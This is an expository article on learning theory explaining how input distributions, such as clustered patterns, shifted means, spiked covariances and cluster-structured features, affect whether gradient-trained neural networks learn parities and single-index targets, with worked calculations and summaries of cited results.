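# How the structure of input data determines whether neural networks learn useful features

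## Features, gradient training and input distributions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. Starting from random values, a program works out which small change to each weight would lower the error on labelled examples, makes those changes, and repeats. Trained networks often contain internal detectors for things that matter, such as eyes or tyres in photographs. They can also memorise the training examples and fail on new ones, fit noise, or ignore rare cases. Which of these happens depends on the network, the training procedure and the distribution of the inputs. Much of classical learning theory deliberately leaves out the input distribution, because its guarantees are meant to hold for every distribution.

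Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, motivate their work with images of lines and rectangles where only the rectangles affect the label. A small example has ten patterns $M_1,\dots,M_{10}$, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another (theorists call such a collection a dictionary). The first three are rectangles and the other seven are lines. An image is $x=\sum_j \phi_j M_j$, where $\phi_j$ is 1 if pattern $j$ is present and 0 if not. The label $y$ is $+1$ when the number of rectangles is odd and $-1$ when it is even.

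The images come from one of two distributions. In the *scattered* distribution, each pattern appears independently with probability 1/2. In the *clustered* distribution, half of the images are drawn from the scattered distribution. In the other half, the three rectangles either all appear or are all absent, with equal probability, while each line still appears independently with probability 1/2.

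### What the first gradient step does

A two-layer network computes

$$g(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

Each term is a hidden neuron. Its weight vector $w_i$ has one entry per pixel, so one can view it as an image. The activation function $\sigma$ is typically the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(z,0)$; Shi and colleagues cap it at 1. The loss measures the error. Shi and colleagues use the hinge loss, the average of $\max(1-y\,g(x),0)$, which is zero when every output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. A gradient step replaces $w_i$ with $w_i-\eta\,\partial L/\partial w_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

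Shi and colleagues start the neurons in pairs with opposite $a_i$, so that the output is zero on every input. The chain rule then gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=a_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,x\,\big].$$

The factor $\sigma'$ is 1 for inputs that activate the neuron and 0 for the rest. Up to scale, the first update is therefore the average of label times input over the examples that activate the neuron, which amounts to adding the images labelled $+1$ and subtracting those labelled $-1$. Shi and colleagues also add a penalty on large weights, set so that it cancels the old random weights in this step and leaves only that average in the hidden weights.

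In the toy example, for a neuron that is active on every image, the average's component along the first rectangle is $\mathbb{E}[y\phi_1]$. In scattered images that contain this rectangle, the other two vary freely, so odd and even totals are equally likely and the contributions cancel. In all-or-none images, the rectangle is present half the time, always with label $+1$, which contributes $\tfrac12$. The clustered distribution mixes the two kinds equally, so each rectangle gets $\tfrac14$. The lines get zero under both distributions. The first step therefore adds $\tfrac14 a_i(M_1+M_2+M_3)$ to the weights with clustered images and nothing with scattered images, although the labelling rule is the same.

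Real neurons do not fire on some images, so the cancellation is only approximate. But when an image contains many patterns, any small group of them has little effect on whether a neuron fires. Shi and colleagues base their analysis of the first step on this.

### Learned features and fixed ones

A feature is a function of the input computed by a hidden neuron or a direction in the hidden layer. Features are useful if a simple classifier on them predicts well. Feature learning means that training aligns the hidden weights with directions relevant to the task. After the clustered step, for example, $w_i\cdot x$ is proportional to the number of rectangles in the image, which is all the label depends on. A construction by Shi and colleagues shows that twelve neurons with this weight direction and suitable biases reproduce the label exactly.

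The alternative is to choose the features before seeing any data and to train only the coefficients $c_j$ in $\sum_j c_j\psi_j(x)$. Random-feature methods draw the hidden weights at random and leave them there. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes a less obvious case. In a very wide network with suitable scaling, each weight has to move so little that the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting point,

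$$g(x;\theta)\approx g(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta g(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The gradient at the start plays the part of a fixed feature list. Researchers call this regime lazy and its opposite rich. A lazy network can still succeed. In the task studied in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), where a network must decide whether two symbols are the same, a lazy network can exploit the different statistics of "same" and "different" pairs, but the amount of training data it needs grows as training becomes lazier.

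Researchers disagree about how to define a feature. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) objects to the neuron-based definition because single neurons in a lazy network stay near their initial values while together they model complicated functions. It proposes features that do evolve in this regime, so lazy networks learn features under its definition but not under the neuron-based one.

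### Parity, samples and statistical queries

An odd-or-even label is a parity. If $z_j=+1$ when pattern $j$ is present and $-1$ when it is absent, the label for three rectangles is the product $z_1z_2z_3$. In general, a parity is $\prod_{j\in S}z_j$ for a hidden subset $S$. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that parities are hard to learn because any two different parities are uncorrelated under uniform inputs. A learner that has found two of the rectangles but mistaken a line for the third therefore agrees with the label exactly half the time.

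The main difficulty in learning parity is computation rather than sample complexity, which is the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given error. With 100 patterns of which 5 matter, there are 75,287,520 possible subsets. Each labelled scattered image rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 40 images will almost always leave only the right subset, but a method still has to find it without trying them all. Gaussian elimination does this by treating each image as one linear equation, modulo 2, for the unknown membership of $S$. Slightly more than 100 images normally determine the solution, but a single wrong label can make it incorrect.

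The statistical query (SQ) model describes learners that work from averages rather than individual examples. The learner submits a function of input and label with values between $-1$ and $1$, and receives the function's average over the distribution, correct only to within a tolerance $\tau$. Averaging the function over roughly $1/\tau^2$ random examples would answer such a query. Mini-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from a batch of examples, fits this description because every coordinate of the gradient formula above is an average over examples. Gaussian elimination does not, because it needs to combine individual examples exactly, which is impossible from averages alone. For parities under uniform inputs, the averages contain almost no information about which parity produced the labels. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) recounts an earlier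 proof that the gradient of a network's loss is essentially the same for every parity.

Whether the SQ model covers gradient descent depends on the batch size and the precision of the gradients. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, consider gradients rounded to precision $\rho$ and batches of $b$ examples with $n$ input bits. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can do no more than an SQ algorithm. If $b<1/(8\rho)$, there are networks on which SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from samples, including Gaussian elimination. At a precision of $2^{-10}$, the imitation result covers batches below 128, while the SQ limit begins to apply somewhere beyond a million times $\log n$. The wide range between them is unsettled. The networks in the imitation proof are circuits built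 for that purpose, so an SQ lower bound remains a sensible guide to ordinary training from random weights, although it does not prove that SGD will fail when batches are small and precision is fine.

*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) broadens the negative result. It reports that gradients carry little information about any class of almost pairwise independent targets, for any regular architecture, any regular loss and any gradient-based method, "unless the input distribution is carefully tuned".

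### Four things that can vary

The outcome of training depends on the input distribution, the labelling rule, the architecture and the optimiser (including the starting weights and batch size). The comparison of clustered with scattered images changed only the inputs. If the images stay scattered but the label becomes $+1$ when at least two of the three rectangles are present, an image with the first rectangle has label $+1$ three times out of four, and $\mathbb{E}[y\phi_1]=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac14$. The first step is then the same as the one that clustered images produced with parity labels. Scattered inputs therefore do not by themselves prevent feature learning, and a comparison can isolate the effect of the inputs only if it holds the rule, architecture and optimiser fixed. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* makes a related general point,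 that well-behaved inputs alone, or a well-behaved target alone, do not guarantee that gradient methods will learn.

The architecture can have the parity computation built in. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) cites a model in which a linear predictor feeds a fixed parity module, and SGD on this model learns parities when the input bits are biased towards one value. The optimiser also matters, as the batch-size thresholds show. So does the supervision, which can determine whether moving away from uniform inputs helps or harms training. In *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025), a one-layer transformer solves parity on unbalanced inputs in a single gradient update, but when training instead supplies intermediate answers as a chain of thought (CoT), every shift away from uniform inputs makes the result worse.

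"The input distribution" can mean the inputs a network trains on or those on which it has to perform. Success at learning a parity on biased bits does not carry over to uniform ones. If each bit is active with probability $\tfrac14$, nearly all training inputs have about a quarter of their $d$ bits active, and a learner cannot tell the true parity from a function that switches to an unrelated parity once more than $\tfrac38 d$ bits are active. Almost all uniform inputs are above that threshold, since about half their bits are active, and training included almost no such inputs. Changing the training distribution can also help a network perform on the original one. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning through Internalization* that a simplified one-layer transformer learns a parity when training first shows the intermediate steps and then drops them one at a time, and that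 the final network computes the parity directly.

### How researchers measure feature learning, and what the measures miss

The most direct check compares hidden weights with directions known in advance. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues ran simulations with parity labels on structured inputs with 100 patterns, 5 of them relevant. After one gradient step, some weights had begun to cluster around the sum of the relevant patterns or its negative, but a classifier trained on the hidden layer scored only about 52%. After two steps, the similarities exceeded 0.99 and the classifier scored about 100%.

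With real data nobody knows the right directions, and even where they are known, a network can compute the right function without using them. Since $\max(t,0)-\max(-t,0)=t$, two ReLU neurons with weights $w$ and $-w$ and opposite output signs together compute $w\cdot x$. Four neurons can therefore represent a linear target $\theta\cdot x$ as two such pairs, with any $w_1$ and $w_2$ that sum to $\theta$. For instance, all four can lie 45 degrees off the line of the target, which gives an absolute cosine similarity of 0.71. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) shows that from width four upwards there are infinitely many such perfect but misaligned solutions. It also proves that, with Gaussian inputs and small enough starting weights, SGD on one example at a time turns every neuron towards $\theta$ or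 $-\theta$. High cosine similarity here comes from the optimiser and its starting point, since zero loss does not require it.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen hidden layer, and it does not require known directions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses what a probe can miss in two-layer linear networks, which compute $W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, changes the hidden layer but not the output. A probe fitted before a series of such changes soon fails. The paper also rearranges the hidden activations of 1,024 training images in a ReLU network for handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label on the training set. In the linear analysis, robustness to noise in the weights determined the hidden layer, but low test error and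 robustness to input noise did not.

Hidden layers can still carry information about function, since a probe refitted after an invertible change would do as well as the old one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly argues that if two representations are similar in the strong sense that both preserve the whole input, they are similar for every deterministic task. Similarity on one task does not imply this strong similarity, because two networks can solve the same task while discarding different irrelevant details.

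How useful a network's features appear in a probe also depends on the probe's task. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using settings that ranged from lazy to rich, then probed them on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Probe accuracy rose as training became richer but dropped sharply at the richest settings, even though accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving.

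Test accuracy and the distance that weights travel are easier to compute, but they are weaker measures. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) compared them on two-layer networks at five settings of such a dial and found nearly identical test accuracy at all five. Weight change and the alignment of the tangent kernel with the labels distinguished some settings early in training but ranked them incorrectly later. The amount of weight change is also a poor guide to where a network began. Among the recurrent networks of Chou and colleagues, those with low-rank starting weights changed most, yet all ended with their classes about equally easy to separate.

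The remaining approach compares the trained network with a kernel method, either by its predictions or by the table of similarities between inputs that each hidden layer produces. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate both for a very wide linear network after one gradient step. Writing $K_x$ for the similarities between the $n$ raw inputs and $y$ for the vector of their targets, the table for hidden layer $\ell$ becomes

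$$K_x+\frac{\eta^2 d_\ell}{n^2}\,K_x\,y\,y^{\top}K_x,\qquad d_\ell=\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}.$$

The added term points towards the targets and grows with depth, so by this measure the features have changed. But if the inputs are isotropic (vary equally in all directions), predictions from the new table are never better than those of a well-tuned regression on the old one. The new table gives better predictions only when the inputs vary sufficiently more along a direction that is also related to the target.

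## Means and covariances that point to what the labels depend on

Shi and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn labels that depend on a hidden subset of dictionary patterns, and that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn every such labelling rule when all patterns appear independently with probability 1/2. One objection to this comparison is that the structured inputs depend on the same hidden subset as the labels. The theorem assumes balanced classes, relevant patterns that all have the same positive correlation with the label, and background patterns that are independent of everything else. If the label depends on whether the number of relevant patterns present is odd or even, then under these assumptions the relevant patterns must depend on one another. If they were independent, with presence coded as $+1$ and absence as $-1$, the average label would be the product of the patterns'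 means. Balanced classes would then require one of those means to be zero, leaving every other relevant pattern uncorrelated with the label. Because the relevant patterns depend on one another, a learner could search for them without seeing any labels.

The construction behind the clustered images described earlier shows the problem most clearly. Daniely and Malach (2020) study it in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* for inputs of $n$ bits, where the label is the parity of an unknown subset of $k$ bits and $k$ is odd. Each bit is coded as $+1$ or $-1$ and has mean zero, so the means don't reveal which bits are relevant. But in half of the inputs the relevant bits all take the same value, which gives any two of them a correlation of 1/2, while every other pair is uncorrelated. In 400 unlabelled inputs, unrelated bits would show chance correlations of about 0.05, so the relevant bits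 would be easy to identify.

Daniely and Malach prove that one gradient step turns some of the neurons towards the sum of the relevant bits, after which training can fit the parity. They also prove that a linear classifier on $N$ fixed features with values between $-1$ and $1$ has a hinge loss of at least

$$\frac12-\frac{\sqrt N\,B}{\sqrt2\cdot 2^{k}}$$

for some choice of the hidden subset, where $B$ limits the size of the coefficients. With $k=20$, $\sqrt N\,B$ has to reach about 740,000 before this bound falls to zero. But the bound applies only to features chosen before seeing any data. A procedure that first grouped the correlated bits, and then built features from the group, would also learn the parity. The positive result is asymptotic too: it requires $k$ to be at most of order $n^{1/10}$, so if one ignores constants, five relevant bits call for about ten million input bits.

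The objection applies to labelling rules like parity, for which no single pattern correlates with the label under uniform inputs. For these rules, it matters whether structure helps in general or only when someone has chosen it to reveal the relevant patterns. Shi and colleagues also cover rules that the objection does not affect. If $k$ is odd and the label is $+1$ when more than half of the relevant patterns are present, then patterns that appear independently with probability 1/2 satisfy all three of the paper's assumptions. The theorem therefore applies even though the inputs contain no information about which patterns matter.

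### Isotropic inputs as a baseline

Much of the theory on this question starts from inputs with no preferred direction. In a single-index model, $x$ is an isotropic Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions and the label is $y=f(w^*\cdot x)$ plus noise, where $w^*$ is an unknown unit vector and $f$ is called the link function. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analyse a family of problems that includes training a single neuron with the correct link function, so only the direction $w^*$ has to be learned. They use online SGD, which uses each example for one step and then discards it, and they rescale the weight vector $w$ to length 1 after every step.

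Random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap $m=w\cdot w^*$ starts at about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. How quickly it grows depends on how $f$ breaks down into Hermite polynomials, which begin

$$\mathrm{He}_1(z)=z,\qquad \mathrm{He}_2(z)=z^2-1,\qquad \mathrm{He}_3(z)=z^3-3z.$$

These polynomials are uncorrelated when $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The information exponent of $f$ is the lowest degree $k\geq1$ that appears in its expansion. It is 1 for ReLU, 2 for $z^2$, and 3 for $z^3-3z$. Since the average of $\mathrm{He}_k(w\cdot x)\,\mathrm{He}_k(w^*\cdot x)$ is $k!\,m^k$, the expected loss near $m=0$ is constant except for terms of order $m^k$ and higher. Ben Arous and colleagues define the exponent as the order of the first of these terms.

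Online SGD provably needs about $d$ examples when $k=1$, about $d\log d$ when $k=2$ and about $d^{k-1}$ when $k\geq3$, up to further logarithmic factors. With $d=1000$ and constants ignored, that is 1,000 examples for $k=1$, 7,000 for $k=2$, 1 million for $k=3$ and 1 billion for $k=4$. For $k\geq2$, almost all of the examples are used in the initial search. Once the overlap is well above zero, the number of further examples needed is at most proportional to $d$.

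A rough calculation shows where the power $k-1$ comes from when $k\geq3$. A step of size $\eta$ raises $m$ by about $\eta m^{k-1}$ on average. It also adds noise in the other $d-1$ directions, and rescaling $w$ to length 1 then shrinks $m$ by a fraction of about $\eta^2d$. So $m$ grows only if $\eta$ is below about $m^{k-2}/d$, which is $d^{-k/2}$ at the start. At that step size, $m$ rises by about $d^{-k+1/2}$ per example, so doubling its starting value of $d^{-1/2}$ takes about $d^{k-1}$ examples.

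### Why using the same batch twice helps

These numbers describe one-pass training. With the squared loss, the gradient depends on the label only through averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]$. A learner restricted to such averages needs at least about $d^{k/2}$ examples, unless it makes exponentially many queries. But a learner can also change the label before averaging. Take $y=z^3-3z$ with $z=w^*\cdot x$ and no noise. Then $\mathbb{E}[yz]=3-3=0$, so the label has no linear correlation with the hidden direction. Its cube does, since

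$$\mathbb{E}[y^3z]=\mathbb{E}\big[z^{10}-9z^8+27z^6-27z^4\big]=945-945+405-81=324.$$

Cubing the label has lowered the information exponent from 3 to 1.

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) define the generative exponent $k^*$ as the lowest information exponent obtainable by transforming the label. They prove that efficient SQ algorithms need about $d^{k^*/2}$ examples when $k^*\geq2$, and give an efficient algorithm that achieves this rate. Every polynomial link function has $k^*$ at most 2, however large its information exponent. Damian and colleagues also construct smooth link functions with arbitrarily large $k^*$, so some single-index problems remain hard on isotropic inputs.

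Gradient descent can transform the label without any change to the loss, provided that it uses an example more than once. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, identified this effect, and Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate it with one neuron whose weights start at zero. The first step on an example $(x,y)$ sets the weights to $\eta\sigma'(0)\,y\,x$. When the same example comes round again, the neuron's input is $\eta\sigma'(0)\|x\|^2y$, which contains the label. The second step therefore adds

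$$\eta\,y\,\sigma'\!\big(\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|^2\,y\big)\,x.$$

If $\sigma'$ has a quadratic term, this expression contains $y^3x$, the combination that worked in the calculation above. On a fresh example, the neuron's input would not contain that example's own label.

Dandi and colleagues compared the two procedures in simulations with a single ReLU neuron, $d=5000$ and batches of 15,000 examples. For the link function $\mathrm{He}_3$, two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with the hidden direction, while steps on fresh batches gave none. For $\mathrm{He}_4$, neither procedure found the direction. That function is even, so replacing $w^*$ with $-w^*$ leaves every label unchanged and no transformation of the label can correlate with $w^*\cdot x$. Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial single-index target, including even ones, to small test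 error from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof covers networks with specially chosen polynomial activations, trained one layer at a time. In their experiment with an ordinary ReLU network and the link function $\mathrm{He}_3$, repeated steps on one batch also reached low test error with a number of examples proportional to $d$.

Some of the apparent difficulty of unstructured inputs therefore came from using each example only once. Parity remains hard because its label $y$ is always $+1$ or $-1$. Any function of such a label has the form $a+by$, so transforming the label cannot create a new correlation.

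Results from 2026 show that a favourable exponent does not determine how many examples a network needs. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) reports that heavy noise can create large gaps between what can be learned from the data and what efficient algorithms achieve, even in problems classed as easy by their generative exponent. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study the constant in front of $d$ for multi-index models, where the label depends on a few hidden directions instead of one. They let the number of examples $n$ grow in proportion to $d$.

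Montanari and Wang divide the hidden directions into easy and hard ones. If the label is a generic function of $z_1$ and $z_2$ that doesn't change when the two are swapped, $z_1+z_2$ is easy and $z_1-z_2$ is hard. A wide enough network learns the easy directions in a fixed number of steps, but after any fixed number of steps its weights are still almost perpendicular to the hard ones. Further progress depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian acquires a downhill direction that overlaps with the hard ones only when $n/d$ is above a certain threshold.

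For the link function $z^2$ without noise, a single neuron with a smooth activation and random starting weights is predicted to start learning the direction at about 6.0 examples per input dimension. The best known spectral algorithm, which estimates the direction from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, starts to work at 0.5. In a thousand dimensions, the neuron therefore needs roughly 6,000 examples and the spectral algorithm 500. Simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions matched the prediction for the neuron. The change in the Hessian is proved, but its connection to the longer-term behavior of gradient descent rests on a heuristic argument and these simulations.

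### Shifting the mean

Parity becomes easier if every bit is more often $+1$ than $-1$. Suppose that all bits are independent with mean $\mu$ and that the label is the product of $k$ of them. For a relevant bit $z_1$, $\mathbb{E}[yz_1]=\mu^{k-1}$, because $z_1$ appears twice and $z_1^2=1$. Its covariance with the label is therefore

$$\mu^{k-1}-\mu\cdot\mu^{k}=\mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2).$$

The covariance is zero for an irrelevant bit. The table gives the result for $k=5$ and the number of examples needed for a relevant bit's covariance to be four standard deviations above the chance fluctuations of an irrelevant bit.

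| Mean $\mu$ of every bit | Covariance of a relevant bit with the label | Share of labels that are $+1$ | Examples for a four-standard-deviation signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | no number suffices |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 52% | about 5,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 80% | about 130 |

The covariance peaks at 0.148, near $\mu=0.82$, and falls at larger $\mu$ because the bits hardly vary. Adding irrelevant bits only raises the chance that one of them looks relevant by accident, so the required number of examples grows logarithmically with the number of irrelevant bits.

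This answers part of the objection, because relevant and irrelevant bits have the same mean and are all independent, so no amount of unlabelled data could distinguish them. The bias helps only by letting the label correlate with individual bits. Malach and colleagues proved in 2021 that gradient methods can learn parities on shifted inputs in linear time, although Shi and colleagues point out that those results rely on specially designed models.

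The bias can differ in size and sign from bit to bit. If bit $j$ has mean $\mu_j$, the covariance of relevant bit $i$ with the label is $(1-\mu_i^2)$ times the product of the other relevant bits' means, so biases chosen at random also work. More generally, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) prove in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* that, with a random shift of the input distribution, SGD on a two-layer ReLU network learns any function of a small fixed set of bits from about $d^2$ examples.

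Their main result concerns Gaussian single-index models. They draw a mean vector $\alpha$ from a standard Gaussian distribution, independently of the target, and centre all inputs on $\alpha$ instead of zero. This shifts the inputs along the hidden direction by $\mu=w^*\cdot\alpha$, which is typically about 1 in size. The shift is equivalent to keeping the inputs centred at zero and replacing $f(z)$ with $f(z+\mu)$. The linear coefficient of the shifted function is $3\mu^2$ for $f=\mathrm{He}_3$ and $k\mu^{k-1}$ for $\mathrm{He}_k$, with the same power of $\mu$ as in the parity calculation. Almost every shift therefore lowers the information exponent to 1. Subtracting the mean from the inputs afterwards does not undo this, because the labels still come from the shifted function.

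On this view, a high information exponent is a coincidence that depends on the link function and the exact mean and variance of the inputs. For $y=z^3-3z$, the average of $yz$ is zero only because the two terms cancel when $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that hard link functions are rare, and suggest that natural noise may explain some of the practical success of gradient methods.

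That suggestion needs several qualifications. The shift is small only in its alignment with the target, since the cosine similarity between $\alpha$ and $w^*$ is about $1/\sqrt d$. It moves every coordinate by about one standard deviation, and the whole vector by about $\sqrt d$. The algorithm that needs only about $d\log^2d$ examples is given the link function. It also needs access to both distributions, because it finds a rough direction with shifted inputs and then switches to unshifted ones. It succeeds with probability close to 1/2, because the random start has the wrong sign half the time. When a ReLU network must also learn an unknown link function, the guarantee requires about $d^2\log d$ examples.

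The rates also leave out a factor that depends on the target. For a parity of 20 bits with $\mu=0.5$, the covariance is only 0.0000014, and detecting it at four standard deviations would take about six trillion examples. A moderate shift removes the growth with $d$ when few bits matter, but it does not make long parities practical to learn.

### Stretching the inputs in one direction

A change in covariance can favour particular directions even when the mean stays at zero. The standard model adds a spike, which is extra variance along one unit vector $v$, so that the covariance becomes $\Sigma=I+\lambda vv^{\top}$. Whether this helps depends on the overlap $r=w^*\cdot v$ between the spike and the hidden direction. For the link function $\mathrm{He}_3$, the average of label times input, which drives the first gradient step, is

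$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x]=3\lambda r^2\,(w^*+\lambda r\,v).$$

A spike perpendicular to $w^*$ leaves this average at zero. A spike with $r=0.5$ and $\lambda=4$ produces an average whose cosine similarity with $w^*$ is 0.76, and a perfectly aligned spike produces one that points in the direction of $w^*$. When the spike overlaps with $w^*$, the variance along $w^*$ is no longer 1, so the terms in $z^3-3z$ no longer cancel, as with a shifted mean.

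The calculation assumes that the labelling rule stays the same while the inputs stretch. If the label instead depends on $w^*\cdot x$ divided by its own standard deviation, the cancellation returns and the average is zero for every spike. An aligned spike can still help in that case by raising the initial correlation between a random neuron's output $w\cdot x$ and $w^*\cdot x$. With $d=1000$, this correlation is about 0.03 for isotropic inputs. An aligned spike of $\lambda=10$ raises it to about 0.10, and $\lambda=1000$ to about 0.71, so training largely skips the search that made targets with high exponents hard to learn. A spike of $\lambda=1000$ perpendicular to $w^*$ lowers the correlation to about 0.02, because much of the neuron's output then varies for reasons unrelated to the label.

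In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) summarise 2023 theorems by Ba and colleagues and by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues as showing that a spike aligned with the target greatly reduces the number of examples needed. According to Cornacchia and colleagues, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that with a large enough spike, about $d^{3+\varepsilon}$ examples suffice for any $\varepsilon>0$, whatever the information exponent. Preconditioning, which rescales the gradient differently in different directions, lowers this to about $d^{1+\varepsilon}$.

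Whitening multiplies the inputs by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ so that they vary equally in all directions. If the labels depend on the standardised projection and training starts from fresh random weights, this makes the problem isotropic again and removes the spike's advantage. Multiplying each gradient by $\Sigma^{-1}$ also corrects for the unequal variances but keeps the original starting weights, so it is equivalent to training on whitened inputs from weights already tilted towards the spike. It also corrects the direction of the step. In the $\mathrm{He}_3$ example with the unchanged labelling rule, $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbb{E}[yx]=3\lambda r^2w^*$, which points exactly at the target even when the spike does not.

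A spike in a random direction has an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with $w^*$, so it adds about $\lambda/d$ to the variance along the target, which is substantial only when $\lambda$ is comparable to $d$. A random mean shift has to be similarly large, since the squared length of $\alpha$ is also about $d$. The inputs of Daniely and Malach need a much smaller spike because it points exactly along the sum of the $k$ relevant bits. When each bit is scaled to have variance 1, the covariance has an eigenvalue of $(k+1)/2$ in that direction and 1 for every background bit, so for $k=5$ the spike adds only 2 to the variance.

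### Many noisy copies of a few hidden variables

In images or genetic data, a strong direction of variation usually comes from something that many measurements share. Cornacchia and Massoulié model this with $N$ hidden variables $s_1,\dots,s_N$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. They divide the $d$ input coordinates into $N$ clusters, and every coordinate in cluster $i$ is a noisy copy of $s_i$:

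$$x_j=s_i\,\xi_j,\qquad m_j=\mathbb{E}[\xi_j],\qquad y=f(s_1,\dots,s_N).$$

The noise variables $\xi_j$ are independent, and $m_j$ measures how reliably coordinate $j$ reflects its hidden variable. The label can be any function of the hidden variables, including their parity. The number of hidden variables stays fixed while $d$ grows.

The theorem requires two conditions on the signal power $v_i=\sum_{j\in C_i}m_j^2$ of each cluster $C_i$. Under the identifiability condition, every cluster holds at least a fixed share of the total power, so that every hidden variable remains detectable. Under the high-SNR condition, the total power grows in proportion to $d$. In the simplest case, where each coordinate equals its hidden variable except that the sign is flipped with probability $\delta$, the total power is $d(1-2\delta)^2$. With clusters of equal size, both conditions then hold for any fixed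 $\delta$ below 1/2.

Under these conditions, a two-layer network trained with one step on the hidden layer and then a fit of the output layer reaches any chosen error from a number of examples that grows only as $\log^2 d$. An example shows why this number depends so little on the dimension. With $d=300$, three equal clusters and $\delta=0.2$, the sum of the 100 coordinates in a cluster averages 60 times the hidden variable, with a standard deviation of 8. A direction that sums the cluster's coordinates therefore recovers the hidden variable almost without error, and adding coordinates makes it more reliable. The network then only has to learn the labels of the eight combinations of hidden variables.

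The first step finds those directions even though the label is a parity, which is uncorrelated with any single hidden variable. For three variables, $y\,s_1=s_2s_3$. The gradient multiplies this by $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$, and the average is nonzero if $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ also contains a term in $s_2s_3$. The size of that term depends on the neuron's random starting overlaps with clusters 2 and 3. For individual uniform bits, each overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$, so their product vanishes as $d$ grows. A cluster combines so many coordinates that its overlap does not shrink as $d$ grows, just as a large aligned spike raised the correlation of a random neuron with its target.

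The high-SNR condition matters for this argument because, as Cornacchia and Massoulié note, earlier work on comparable Gaussian mixtures kept the total signal power fixed as $d$ grew, and the number of examples needed still rose linearly with $d$. Their general proof also requires a polynomial activation of degree at least $2^N$ and a width of order $2^N$, so it suits problems with only a few hidden variables. In the special case of equal clusters with random sign flips, they prove a version for ReLU networks that tolerates much weaker signals but excludes some label functions.

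Their simulations used ordinary SGD to train both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons to learn the parity of three hidden variables. At $\delta=0.2$, the number of examples needed for a test loss below 0.05 was roughly constant once $d$ was large enough. At $d=300$, that number rose as $\delta$ approached 1/2, where the coordinates lose all connection to the hidden variables.

The test on real data used the activity of around 10,500 genes in about 12,000 human blood cells. Cornacchia and Massoulié trained a network with 128 hidden neurons to distinguish three groups of cell types from the $d$ most variable genes, which they selected without using the labels. The correlations between genes formed blocks, as in the model, and the estimated signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.29. For a given number of training cells, accuracy was nearly the same for all $d$ from 200 upwards.

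This result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The three groups are already well separated in a two-dimensional plot of the same data, so classifying them does not require learning anything like a parity. If the first 200 genes contain nearly all the useful information, adding more genes would leave accuracy unchanged even if the theorem's mechanism played no role. A stronger test would use the same gene data and compare labels that depend on the large blocks with labels that depend on variation outside them.

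### What remains of the objection

Cornacchia and Massoulié use the same input distribution for every label function. With three hidden variables, there are 256 ways to assign two labels to the eight combinations, and the inputs give no information about which one applies. Their model therefore avoids the objection to the dictionary result, which requires the joint distribution of the relevant patterns to suit the labelling rule. But the inputs and labels are still aligned in a broader sense, because the labels depend only on the variables that produce the large correlations in the inputs. The theorem does not cover a label that depends on the noise in a few individual coordinates.

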